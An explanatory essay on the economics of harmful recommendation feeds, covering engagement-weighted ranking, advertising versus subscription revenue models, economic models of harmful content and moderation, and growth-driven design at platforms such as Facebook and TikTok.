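# Economic incentives behind harmful recommendation systems, beyond advertising revenue

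## How do platforms earn money, and how does a feed choose what to show?

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders the items each user of an online service sees. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X use these systems to fill their feeds, and Netflix, Amazon and the games platform Roblox use similar methods to suggest films, products and games. Critics blame these systems for compulsive use, distress among young people, and the spread of hostility and falsehood. Many of these critics blame advertising in particular, arguing that because advertisers pay for attention, companies will hold as much of it as they can, regardless of the effect on users.

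Advertising probably explains part of the harm recommendation systems cause. But services with very little advertising also run these systems, and some of them track clicks and hours just as closely. To work out how much advertising explains, readers need to know something about how a feed ranks posts and how platforms make money from use.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

A large platform holds far more material than anyone could look at. *Better Feeds*, an expert report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), describes the usual way platforms narrow it down. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then selects candidates using a fast, rough method, because the pool can contain billions of items. A slower model scores each candidate for a specific user at a specific moment, and the platform orders the candidates by score. Finally,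 the platform adjusts the order for secondary reasons, such as preventing one prolific friend from filling the screen.

The social network X is unusually open about how its feed works. xAI published the code behind X's "For You" feed in January 2026 and a major update that May (nisalrenuja, 2026). According to the code's documentation, xAI's *x algorithm*, the feed draws candidate posts both from accounts the user follows and from everyone else. A single model then scores all the candidates together.

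The scoring model predicts engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Arvind Narayanan explains why in a primer for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company may want advertising revenue, satisfied users or even a healthier public debate, but those goals don't determine whether to show a given person a given post at a given moment. Clicks and likes can guide that decision because the platform can record a user's response to each post within seconds. Engineers therefore knowingly use engagement as a proxy for the larger goals.

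The system predicts how a user will respond to a post from how similar users behaved towards similar posts. These predictions are often wrong. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and TikTok users with a little over 5%. The method is still useful across many users and posts because it finds posts that will do well with large numbers of people and matches niche material to the few who want it.

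The system then combines the predictions in a weighted sum:

score = (weight₁ × chance of a like) + (weight₂ × chance of a comment) + (weight₃ × chance of a share) + …

The model learns the chances from past behaviour, and people at the company choose the weights. The sum is the feed's ranking objective, which is the quantity its ordering maximises. dicemanorama (2026) counts 19 predicted actions in an annotated walkthrough of X's May 2026 code, with negative weights for the ones the company would rather not provoke. In 2018 Facebook adopted a formula that added up likes, reactions, reshares and comments, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting. YouTube ranks mainly by expected watch time. Before 2012 it ranked by clicks, and uploaders responded with sexualised thumbnails and other clickbait. Some platforms instead train a neural network to predict a post's overall value,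 but someone still has to decide beforehand how much a like or a follow counts in the training data.

An invented example shows how much hangs on the weights. Post A is a photograph of a friend's new dog. Post B is a complaint about cyclists. For one user, the model predicts the following:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score, equal weights | Score, comments weighted five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
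| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

With equal weights, the dog post ranks first. If each comment counts five times as much, the complaint about cyclists scores nearly twice as high as the dog post. The two tie at 0.115 when the comment weight is 1.5. This can happen without anyone at the company favouring complaints. An engineer might raise the weight because they see comments as a sign of people connecting, but that lifts every post that draws comments, including quarrels. People comment on things they hate as well as things they love, which is one of several reasons why behaviour is a poor guide to what users want.

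Weights can also lower a post's score. Suppose 2% of viewers would hide post B, the complaint, and the company gives hiding a weight of minus 10. The complaint's score then drops by 0.20 to 0.09, and it ranks below the dog post again.

A company usually decides between a weight of one and a weight of five by running an A/B test, an experiment that gives random groups of users different versions of a product. Half the users in the test might get the old weight and half the new one. If, after two weeks, the second group has written more comments and opened the app a little more often, the company gives everyone the new weight. The next proposed change starts from that version, so the feed comes to reflect the results of many tests.

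A two-week test can only detect effects that appear within two weeks. If quarrels raise usage at first but gradually drive people away over a year, the test will count them as a success. Moehring and colleagues add that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and they want platforms to exclude some users from each design change for 12 months or more to measure slower effects. Platforms therefore use engagement twice, in the score itself and in the test that determines whether they keep a new score. A team that rebuilt its ranking around users' survey answers would still have to pass a test based on visits and minutes.

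### The harms at issue

The weighted sum accounts for harm only if someone adds a measure of it. Moehring and colleagues group harms to individuals by how they arise. A system can show someone a harmful item, such as encouragement to self-harm. It can lead people to use the platform so much that it harms them, even if no single item is objectionable. It can also connect users with people who harass them, or spread private material about them.

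Four kinds of harm dominate the argument about incentives, and they differ mainly in who is harmed. Compulsive use harms the person scrolling, who loses sleep and time to a habit they would like to break. Distress, from a stream of posts about dieting for example, also falls mostly on the user. Hostility harms people other than the user. A user may thoroughly enjoy a post that abuses a minority, and the people it abuses may not even have an account. Misinformation harms both users and others, since a reader who believes a false medical claim may suffer for it, and so may the reader's children.

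This matters for the economics because a user who is worse off can, in principle, notice and leave or refuse to pay. Someone harmed from outside the service can do neither. A business that depended entirely on satisfied customers might therefore have a reason to reduce compulsive use but none to reduce abuse that its customers enjoy. Even the incentive to reduce compulsive use is uncertain, since people who feel hooked do not leave easily. Some damage also can't be captured by listing the people harmed. Moehring and colleagues describe systemic harms as those that occur on a large scale, grow through feedback between the system and its surroundings, and weaken rights or institutions. Such harms tend to continue after the design that caused them is gone.

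These claims are closer to allegations than findings. Researchers outside the companies often lack data and can seldom test a different ranking under realistic conditions, so the strength of the evidence varies a good deal from one harm to the next.

### What each revenue model multiplies

A company's revenue model is the way it gets paid. Under each of the main models, income is roughly a few factors multiplied together, and engagement raises only some of them.

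| Revenue model | What the company multiplies | Terms that engagement raises |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | users × time per user × ads per minute × price per ad | time directly; users and price more slowly |
| Subscription | subscribers × monthly fee × months kept | months kept; also subscribers, where free users go on to pay |
| Purchases and gifts | spenders × spending per spender × the platform's cut | spenders and spending, if time leads to buying |

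When a platform sells advertising, more time in the feed directly gives it more chances to show ads. Users who return often also give their friends a reason to join. This is a network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join or become more active. Users' clicks also provide data that helps the company target its ads, and advertisers will pay more for targeted ads. The number of ads per minute differs from the other factors because the company sets it directly, and too many ads may drive users away.

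Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes figures that show how these terms affect revenue. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported 14% more ad impressions than a year before and a 12% higher average price per ad. Together, these increases imply a rise of nearly 28% in advertising revenue, close to the reported 27%. The number of people who used a Meta app on a given day grew by only 3%, so most of the extra impressions must have come from showing each person more ads, through longer use, more ads per minute or both.

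A subscriber who listens for an extra hour pays nothing extra for it. The music service Spotify had 281 million paying subscribers in the third quarter of 2025, according to Spotify's *Q3 2025 Shareholder Deck* (2025), and Quartr's *Spotify Technology (SPOT) Q3 2025 earnings summary* puts the average income from each at €4.53 a month. Over three months that makes €3.82 billion, close to the €3.83 billion that Spotify reported. The figures match almost by definition, but the calculation doesn't include hours of listening, which affect income only if they affect whether people sign up and stay. Hours are therefore valuable to a subscription business only as far as they predict retention, the share of users who are still there after a given time. That could lead to a gentler feed, or to much the same feed if the people who listen longest are the ones who renew.

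Roblox makes its money largely by selling Robux, a virtual currency that players spend inside games. MMOHuts' *Roblox reports big revenue and bookings growth in Q4 and 2025* gives 36.7 million monthly paying users in the last quarter of 2025, each spending an average of $20.18 a month. Over three months, that comes to about $2.2 billion, which matches the company's bookings (the value of what it sold) for the quarter. In 2025 as a whole, Roblox paid more than $1.5 billion of its $6.8 billion in bookings to the developers who make the games (Roblox, 2026).

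The gap between time spent and money earned is easier to see on Roblox than on a service funded by advertising. In that last quarter Roblox had 144 million daily active users (people who use the service on a given day), and roughly one monthly payer for every four of them. CUNY's *Roblox wants to grow up. Can it grow its bottom line too* (2025) describes an 11-year-old who plays very often and gets Robux once a year. An advertising company would earn something each time she played, but Roblox earns from her only about once a year, plus whatever it gains if her presence keeps higher-spending friends playing. The company also has some choice about whether to favour playing time or quick revenue. Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026) reports that in 2026 Roblox shifted its recommendations towards games that keep players for longer and away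 from games that bring in money quickly.

### How much of the money is advertising

Meta earns almost all of its revenue from advertising. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that advertising brought in $63.06 billion of the company's $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is 97.6%, the same share as in the previous quarter. Meta credited its AI-powered recommendations with helping both engagement and income, but did not say how much of the growth they caused.

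Spotify's revenue mix is nearly the reverse. In the same quarter, it earned €4,487 million from subscriptions and €482 million from advertising, so advertising made up 9.7% of revenue (杨, 2026, *Spotify 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 5.18 亿欧元*). Yet only 306 million of its 788 million monthly users subscribe (Cobb, 2026, *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%*). Over the quarter, a free listener brought in about €1 in advertising and a subscriber nearly €15 in fees, which suggests that Spotify values the free service mostly as a way to find future subscribers.

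These percentages don't measure how much each motive is to blame. Nearly every motive at Meta eventually leads to advertising revenue, so we can't use its accounts to separate a wish to sell ads from a wish to have more users than TikTok. A company that earns a small share of its revenue from advertising can still care how many hours people spend on its product. Roblox opens its annual report for 2025 with 124 billion hours of use, alongside its bookings. That is about 2.7 hours a day for each of its 127 million average daily users. Even Meta warns investors, in the list of risks attached to its second-quarter results, that it puts gaining users, keeping them active and giving them a good experience ahead of short-term earnings. The warning is boilerplate, and growth now may simply bring advertising revenue later, but it describes a company that will sometimes give up revenue today to have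 more people using its products more.

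## Would a platform still promote harmful content if users paid for it?

*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) presents a small economic model in which a subscription platform may profit from harmful content if users care how active other people are. If they don't care, the platform has no reason to show harmful content. Users who feel worse after using a service should be willing to pay less for it, so a platform that relies on fees should lose money by making its feed worse.

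Here, "harmful content" means content that lowers users' wellbeing while increasing the time they spend on the platform. The model therefore applies to compulsive use and distress, but not to abusive content that users enjoy.

### Staying longer and getting less out of it

The platform chooses h, the share of harmful content in the feed, anywhere from 0 to 1. Each user then decides whether to join and how much time, q, to spend. In the paper's online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues write the net value of the service to a user as

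v = the largest value, over all q, of u(q, h) − w(1 + a)q

Here u is the benefit the user gets, w is the value of an hour of their time, and a is the amount of advertising that comes with each hour of content. Advertising therefore takes users' time much as a fee takes their money. Users also differ in how much they like the platform for personal reasons. A user joins if this personal liking plus v is at least equal to the fee, which is zero on a service funded by advertising.

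Users can spend more time on a platform even as they get less value from it, because how long they stay depends on what the next minute is worth to them, while whether they join depends on what the whole experience is worth. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who dislikes coming across toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments when they see one. More toxic posts would keep this user online longer and leave them worse off.

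Take an invented user whose time is worth $1 an hour and whose daily benefit from q hours, in dollars, is (3 + h)q − q²/2 − 3.25h. Compared with a clean feed (h = 0), a wholly harmful one (h = 1) makes each extra hour worth $1 more to her, because there is always another quarrel to follow. It also costs her $3.25 a day in distress, however briefly she visits. With no ads and no fee, she chooses as follows:

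| | Clean feed | Harmful feed |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a day | 2 | 3 |
| Benefit | $4.00 | $4.25 |
| Cost of her time | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Net value | $2.00 | $1.25 |

Anyone who looked only at her hours would conclude that she preferred the harmful feed.

A survey experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, with 4,120 participants, offers some evidence that real people behave like this. Those shown a larger number of toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a rise of 18% relative to the average. The researchers also asked how much participants would want to be paid to read similar posts in a later task. They found suggestive evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a comparable neutral one, but swearing made no significant difference. Hateful posts may therefore be harmful in the model's sense, while merely profane ones may not be.

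An advertising platform's profit in the model is

p(h) × a × Q − c(Q, h)

where Q is the total time that all users spend, p(h) is the price of an ad, and c is the cost of running the service. Raising h has two effects on Q. The users who stay spend longer, but some users leave because v has fallen. If the first effect is larger, total time rises and the platform can show more ads. At 20 cents of advertising revenue an hour, the invented user brings in 60 cents a day on the harmful feed and 40 cents on the clean one, leaving aside the nuisance of the ads themselves.

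The price of an ad depends on how much harmful content a platform shows, because advertisers may not want to appear next to it. This gives an advertising platform a reason to limit such content that a subscription platform lacks, but it may be a weak one. Many advertisers voiced concern after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that the average price of a thousand ad views on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. Ad prices change for many reasons, so this only hints that advertisers' objections don't last.

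On a subscription platform, a is zero and the company sets a fee, τ. Harmful content lowers v, so it lowers the fee that any given number of subscribers will pay. The extra hours bring in no money and cost something to serve. The platform therefore does best with h = 0. If the invented user has no other reason to like or dislike the service, the platform could charge her up to $2.00 a day for the clean feed but only $1.25 for the harmful one.

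### When subscribers pay for each other's activity

That argument treats subscribers as independent of one another. This is reasonable for a film library, where it makes little difference to one customer how long the others watch, but not for a social network or an online game, where other people's activity is much of what the customer is buying.

Network effects can make a harmful feed bring in more subscription revenue than a clean one. Suppose a service with a clean feed has 100 subscribers who each pay $10 a month. Without network effects, a harmful feed would drive away five of them and force the fee down to $9. But if the harmful feed also makes everyone post and reply more, and each subscriber values the others' extra activity at $2 a month, the remaining 95 will pay $11 each, which raises monthly revenue from $1,000 to $1,045.

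| | Subscribers | Monthly fee | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean feed | 100 | $10 | $1,000 |
| Harmful feed, no network effects | 95 | $9 | $855 |
| Harmful feed, others' activity adds $2 | 95 | $11 | $1,045 |

The harmful feed now earns $45 more than the clean one before any extra running costs, which is a fairly thin margin. With 95 subscribers, the harmful feed breaks even only if the added activity is worth about $1.53 to each of them. At a fee of $11, the service needs to keep at least 91 subscribers to break even.

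Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues derive the general version in their appendix, as Result 6. They let the benefit u depend on Q, everyone's total activity, as well as on the user's own time and the share of harmful content. The platform then chooses Q and h to maximise

τ(Q, h) × N − c(Q, h)

where N is the number of subscribers and τ(Q, h) is the fee at which total activity comes to exactly Q. If the platform shows a positive amount of harmful content, but not the maximum, then at the best choice of h a little more of it must add as much to revenue as to cost:

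∂τ/∂h × (N + τ × ∂N/∂τ) + τ × ∂N/∂h = ∂c/∂h

The right-hand side is positive because more active users cost more to serve. Whether harmful content is profitable therefore depends on the left-hand side, which has three parts.

- **∂τ/∂h** is the change in the fee. It is positive if harmful content raises total activity. Each subscriber is then more active, so the platform can reach the same total with fewer subscribers and charge them more.
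- **N + τ × ∂N/∂τ** is the gain from charging one dollar more: a dollar from every subscriber, minus the fees of those who cancel. With 100 subscribers at $10, it is positive if fewer than ten would cancel over the extra dollar.
- **τ × ∂N/∂h** is the revenue lost when people leave because the feed is nastier. It is always negative.

Harmful content can therefore be profitable if it raises total activity and if the user base is large and not very sensitive to price. Even then, the gain from the higher fee has to exceed the loss from people leaving. Result 6 shows only that a subscription platform *can* profit from harmful content, not how often one would.

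A network can meet the condition on price even if it is a monopolist. A monopolist normally raises its price until a further increase would gain it nothing, which would leave the second part at about zero. A network has a reason to stop earlier, because every subscriber who cancels takes some activity away from the others. Its best fee can therefore be one that most subscribers would still pay if it went up a little.

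Result 6 also depends on subscribers valuing each other's activity, not just the number of subscribers. If they cared only about the number, harmful content would lower the fee a platform could charge at any given number of subscribers, as it does without network effects. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues find it more plausible that subscribers value activity, because people want new material to look at and may spend more time on a service when others do.

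The 95 remaining subscribers are not clearly worse off, even though the content is called "harmful". The platform profits only if, for the same number of subscribers, the livelier network benefits them more than the nastier feed harms them. Each of them would prefer a clean feed on a service where everyone else stays busy, but the platform can't sell that to all of them at once. In the model, the people who cancel clearly lose, and the platform captures the gain through the fee.

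That conclusion assumes that life off the platform stays the same however busy the platform becomes, which seems doubtful, especially for teenagers. A girl may pay more for a livelier network, without being any better off, because being the only one in her class without it has become more painful. UNSW Business School's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* describes a model of this trap by Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton, who compare harmful networks to parties that people would rather skip but feel obliged to attend because others are going. In their model, a platform that intensifies the contest for likes and followers tends to grow even as its users suffer. They don't study subscription fees, but the same pressure that makes people join could also make them pay.

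### Moderation and investment under a fee

The revenue model affects a platform's decision to delete posts differently from its decision to promote them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues prove that an advertising platform can profit from showing harmful content while removing some of it, if the visible removals please enough users to keep them on the service.

*Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) compares moderation under advertising and under subscription. In its model, each user has a value x between 0 and 1 for how extreme their posts are, where extreme content includes hate speech, graphic violence and bullying. Users gain k × x from posting, so the most extreme users value posting most. Everyone also gains a fixed amount R from reading, minus a loss for each post more extreme than their own. The platform can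 choose a cutoff and delete every post above it.

An advertising platform in this model earns the same amount from every user, so it wants as many as possible. Deleting extreme posts drives away the people who write them and attracts milder people. This is worthwhile if k is below √(2R), in which case the platform sets its cutoff at √(2R). A subscription platform moderates only if k is below a lower threshold, but it then sets a much stricter cutoff, √(2R/3), and charges a fee of 2R/3.

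Setting R at 0.3 in these formulas gives the following:

| | Users care little about posting (k = 0.2) | Users care more about posting (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Deletes posts above 0.77; serves users from 0 to 0.77 | Deletes posts above 0.77; serves users from 0 to 0.77 |
| Subscription | Deletes posts above 0.45; serves users from 0 to 0.45 | Deletes nothing; serves users from 0.68 to 1 |

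An advertising platform is more likely to moderate, but a subscription platform is stricter when it does. A fee puts off mild users, who gain least from posting. The people who remain are fairly extreme and don't much mind each other's posts, so deleting posts does little to attract more customers. If posting matters less to everyone, the platform can earn more by offering mild users a calm place, which it maintains by removing many posts.

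The subscribers to the unmoderated service in the table are the most extreme third of the population, and their fees give the owner no reason to protect the non-subscribers they abuse.

Liu and colleagues checked their predictions against 103 social media platforms. Only two did not moderate content, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Among the rest, platforms funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive written policies. Both findings fit the model, but two platforms are very few to generalise from, and platforms may not enforce their policies as written. Liu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

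Liu and colleagues' result can't simply replace that of the 2024 model, because their model leaves out the time users spend on the platform. In their model, an advertising platform earns money per user, so it has no motive to keep anyone scrolling, and extreme posts only put readers off. In the 2024 model, harmful posts hold readers' attention. Real platforms probably carry both kinds of post. Liu and colleagues also find that strong network effects make moderation less likely under either revenue model, because losing any user makes the service less valuable to the rest.

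A service can improve its content by spending money as well as by deleting posts. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim, 2026) ranks revenue models by how much a monopoly platform invests in quality. A subscription service invests the most, a hybrid that charges fees and shows ads invests less, and a purely ad-funded service invests the least.

Advertising can lower the quality of a platform's content for reasons unrelated to compulsive use. A film service might charge keen viewers $15 a month. Advertising makes it worthwhile to also admit casual viewers, who would never pay $15, on a cheap or free plan. But keen viewers can switch to that plan too, and better films will tempt more of them to do so. As ads become more profitable, the service opens more of its catalogue to casual viewers and gains less from improving it. In Ichihashi and colleagues' simplest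 example, quality falls gradually as ad revenue rises until, past a certain point, the platform stops investing in quality and offers its content for free.

"Quality" in this ranking means whatever makes people value the content more, and such content can still be harmful. A service could spend heavily on programmes that keep people up until three in the morning. The ranking also depends on the assumptions. Ichihashi and colleagues show that higher ad revenue can increase investment if better content makes the ads beside it more valuable, or if content is costly to provide and takes effort to consume. They note that an earlier model by Choi and Jeon gives the opposite result for hybrids. That model treats all consumers alike, so it leaves out the problem that keen viewers may move to the cheap plan.

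Consumers are not necessarily better off with the higher-quality service, either. In an example where quality is fixed, the subscription service prices out a quarter of consumers. An ad-supported service leaves consumers worse off on average when each ad earns little, because the ads are annoying. It leaves them better off on average when ads earn enough for the service to open its content to more people.

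### Foresight and the monthly fee

The case for subscriptions depends heavily on users knowing what they are buying. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) makes this assumption explicit. In its model, a consumer sees how addictive each service is, decides which ones to join, and then chooses how much attention to give them. More addictive services have a stronger pull once she has joined, but she knows this in advance and can stay out. If platforms charge a price that doesn't depend on attention, they make their services as unaddictive as possible, because addictiveness puts people off joining and earns nothing afterwards.

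The result changes if the user lacks that foresight. Suppose the invented user from earlier forgets about the $3.25 of daily distress when she decides whether to subscribe. She then values the harmful feed at $4.50 a day, though it is worth only $1.25 to her, and still values the clean feed at $2.00. A subscription platform would therefore sell her the harmful feed, even without network effects.

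Most real populations would include both kinds of user. If 45 people in 100 make her mistake and the rest foresee the harm, the platform can sell the harmful feed to those 45 at $4.50 each and collect $202.50 a day. Selling the clean feed to all 100 at $2.00 brings in $200. With 44 such people, the clean feed wins by $2. The numbers are arbitrary, but the existence of a tipping point isn't peculiar to them. Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), in *Addictive Platform Design*, study platforms that profit from engagement and serve a mixture of "rational" users, who take the harm into account when they join, and "naive" users, who don't. A monopoly in their model shows little harmful content if most users are rational and a lot if few are. (Most of their paper concerns rival platforms, whose effect on each other is a separate matter.)

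The evidence on how many users are naive is fairly worrying. Banchio and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Sagioglou and Greitemeyer in which people expected to feel better after using Facebook but felt worse. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of social media users with self-control problems at up to 60%. The share who are naive may be lower, because someone with self-control problems can know that she will scroll for too long and therefore refuse to pay, like the consumer in Ichihashi and Kim's model.

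A monthly subscription also gives people repeated chances to learn that they misjudged the service and cancel. A platform that relied on naive subscribers would have to keep replacing them, unless they never connected their mood with the app. Fees therefore probably protect users more than they do in these models, where people make a single decision. Fees offer less protection to people who forget to cancel or who blame themselves instead of the feed.

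The argument for subscriptions depends on a flat fee like Spotify's. If a service instead charges s for each hour, the user's cost in the 2024 model becomes (w + s)q, which has the same form as the cost under advertising, w(1 + a)q, with s in place of w × a. The platform's revenue is s × Q, so it again earns more when total time rises. Charging by the hour therefore gives the platform the same incentive as advertising, even if every user foresees the harm and nobody cares what anyone else is doing. It also removes the advertisers who might have objected to the content.

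At 40 cents an hour, the hypothetical user would spend 1.6 hours a day on the clean feed and pay 64 cents. On the harmful feed, she would spend 2.6 hours and pay $1.04. She would still join the harmful feed because, after accounting for the distress and the charge, she would be about 13 cents a day better off than if she stayed away. Few social platforms bill by the hour, but gifts and in-game purchases are more like an hourly charge than a flat fee when people who stay longer also buy more.

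## Why does the pursuit of users and market share encourage harmful design?

A social media company has reasons to want more users even if they don't bring in money yet. Each new user gives the others another person to talk to and supplies behavioural data that improves the feed's predictions. Size also keeps rivals out. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, point out that people may join the dominant platform because so many others already use it, even if they prefer the design of a smaller one.

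Companies can pursue user growth well before it brings in revenue. In December 2011, more than 425 million people a month used Facebook on a phone, where the company did not yet show ads. In its prospectus for investors, quoted in MarTech's *Facebook Files To Go Public, The S-1 Is Live*, the company still called mobile use a key priority because it would help to "maintain and grow our user base". Facebook later added mobile ads, so growth and advertising are hard to separate in its history, but a network that relied on fees would have wanted those users too.

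### Usage as a target for staff and investors

Facebook's growth stalled at around 90 million users in 2008, according to Where's Your Ed At's *The People Deliberately Killing Facebook*, which draws on Steven Levy's *Facebook: The Inside Story*. Chamath Palihapitiya, then a vice-president, proposed focusing on monthly active users, the number of people who use the service in a given month. People who sign up and never return don't count towards this figure, so the company had to keep bringing members back.

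In 2015, Facebook growth executive Alex Schultz told startup founders about one way the company brought back users who tried to leave, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. It got their friends to send them friend requests, which gave it a reason to notify them. Once they came back, it found them more friends. A returning user adds the same amount to the monthly user count whether they left out of boredom or because the site was making them miserable.

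Andrew Bosworth, another vice-president, defended Facebook's growth methods in a June 2016 internal memo that leaked in March 2018. The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018) reproduces it in full. Bosworth wrote that Facebook connects people even though someone might die after bullying, or in a terrorist attack planned with its tools. In his view, connecting people justified all the company's work on growth, including "questionable contact importing practices". He denied that the company did this for its share price and gave a competitive reason instead: "The best products don't win. The ones everyone use win."

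When the memo leaked, Bosworth said he hadn't agreed with it even when he wrote it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that he and most of the staff had strongly disagreed with it. But Morris (2018), in *Facebook Employees Are Reportedly Deleting Controversial Internal Messages*, observes that the remark about contact importing is hard to dismiss as provocation, because Facebook had collected detailed call logs from many users. The memo suggests that senior staff knew some of their growth methods were dubious, though it is weak evidence that Facebook's leaders accepted deaths for the sake of growth.

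Facebook employees had a financial stake in growth. Until 2019, the company based bonuses on factors such as user growth, sharing and product quality, according to Dice's *Facebook Pins Tech Pro Bonuses on 'Social Issues'* (2019). That February, it switched to rewarding progress on social issues, including safety and security. Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told Fortune (2019) that there was no easy formula for measuring such progress.

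Under the new bonuses, individual evaluations were still tied to numbers. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Still Prioritizing Scale Over Safety*, hitting an assigned metric could count for a high percentage of a product manager's evaluation, and the resulting rating determined the manager's pay by formula. In an earlier press report, summarised in Towson University's *Facebook culture described as ‘cult-like’, review process blamed* (2019), more than a dozen former employees said that performance reviews ranking staff against each other pushed them to release features that drove engagement without fully considering the long-term effects. But a manager's assigned metric may not have been engagement, so the pay formula alone doesn't show that Facebook paid people to increase engagement.

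Some shareholders want executive pay to reflect safety as well. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) supports a proposal that Meta study the idea. It also warns investors that lawsuits and new laws may force Meta to redesign its platforms, which could reduce engagement and make ad targeting less efficient.

Investors also watch user numbers. On 2 February 2022, Meta reported that Facebook's daily active users had fallen from 1.93 billion to 1.929 billion, which TechCentral's *Meta shares plunge 20% as Facebook growth evaporates* (2022) describes as the first quarter-to-quarter decline. Meta's shares fell by about 26% the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Mark Zuckerberg’s wealth plunges by $24 billion after Meta shares fall* (2022) puts the loss in the company's value at more than $230 billion, while Michigan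 Public's *Facebook just had its worst day ever on Wall Street* (2022) puts it at more than $250 billion.

The lost users had brought in little of Meta's revenue. The company's revenue the year before was about $115 billion, so a million average users out of 1.93 billion would account for roughly $60 million a year. If the dip mattered to investors, it was probably as a sign that growth was ending.

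But investors had other bad news that day. Meta expected Apple's new privacy settings to cost it $10 billion in sales that year, and it had lost $10 billion on virtual reality in 2021. Ortutay (2022) attributes the initial fall in the shares to the virtual reality spending and a weak revenue forecast. No one can say how much of the fall in Meta's share price came from the user count. Zuckerberg pointed to competition from TikTok, and Meta was already promoting Reels, its own version of TikTok's short videos.

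### Users who wish the service didn't exist

A company that judges its success by usage counts every active user in its favor, including people who would rather the service had never existed. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) used an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students to measure how common such users are. The experiment took place in the summer of 2023, first with TikTok and then with Instagram.

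The researchers first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a computer would generate an offer. A student selected for the study would receive it if it was higher than an amount they had said they would accept. Students who asked for more than they needed could therefore lose the deal but couldn't raise the payment.

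They then asked students the same question again, this time telling them to assume that all the other participating students at the university had been asked to deactivate too. Finally, they asked whether students would want all participants, including themselves, to deactivate for four weeks. Students could ask for money in return or offer to pay for it to happen.

| Over four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
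|---|---|---|
| Leaves alone | Needs to be paid $55 | Needs to be paid $47 |
| Leaves after other participants have had the same request | Needs to be paid $39 | Needs to be paid $37 |
| Leaves together with all participants | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The fall from $55 to $39 is an ordinary network effect. Bursztyn and colleagues call the change of sign in the last row a "product market trap", in which people use a product because others do, though they would be better off if nobody did.

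The paper's definitions allow a rough estimate of how much worse off people are when they are left out. An average TikTok user is $24 worse off using TikTok alongside everyone else than if nobody used it. Being the only one to leave would make them another $55 worse off, or about $79 worse off than in a month when nobody has TikTok. The same calculation for Instagram gives $53.

A platform can therefore become harder to leave without becoming better. If TikTok made being off the app $10 more painful, the average user would need to be paid $65 to leave while everyone else stayed. A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), points out that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts and X hides full threads. It also suggests that companies may design notifications to make people fear missing out. These features would be useful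 to a platform however it makes money.

There are two reasons to treat the dollar figures with caution. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the services more. The researchers would deactivate accounts on a large scale only if they recruited over two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. Their doubt probably made the results less striking, because students who thought large-scale deactivation was more likely placed a more negative value on the platform.

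The students might also have been expressing a general dislike of phones or technology companies. To check, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. Users placed a clearly positive value on everyone keeping the apps, which suggests that general dislike can't explain the results for TikTok and Instagram.

Answers to a simpler survey question were less consistent. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, though 60% would pay for the shared four-week break. Among Instagram users, 57% preferred a world without Instagram, but 46% would pay for the break. A month off is a smaller change than losing the platform entirely, which might explain why the break had more support among TikTok users, but not why it had less among Instagram users. The evidence for a trap is fairly strong among these students, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and older adults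 may be less afraid of missing out.

### The contest for likes

Akerlof, Holden and Thornton's model of harmful networks explains how such a trap can form. As UNSW Business School describes it, "instigators" join early because they gain visibility and status. Their presence puts pressure on others, until even "resistors", who dislike the platform, join because they would lose too much socially by staying away. A small number of early adopters can be enough to start this process (UNSW, 2026).

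How harmful the network becomes depends on the "salience of esteem", the economists' term for how much a platform makes people care about how they compare with others. It is low on work tools such as Dropbox and Slack, and high on platforms that display likes, views and follower counts. Users of those platforms put more and more effort into self-promotion, but they can't all move up the ranking, so much of the effort is wasted. The network tends to grow as this contest, which Holden calls a "rat race", intensifies.

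Between 2019 and 2021, Instagram tested hiding public like counts for some users, with the stated aim of making the app "less of a competition". According to UNSW Business School, other research has found that removing visible likes reduced loneliness and negative feelings. Instagram eventually let users hide the counts but left them visible by default. This is consistent with the model's prediction for a company that wants growth, but it doesn't prove that growth was the reason, since some users may like seeing the counts.

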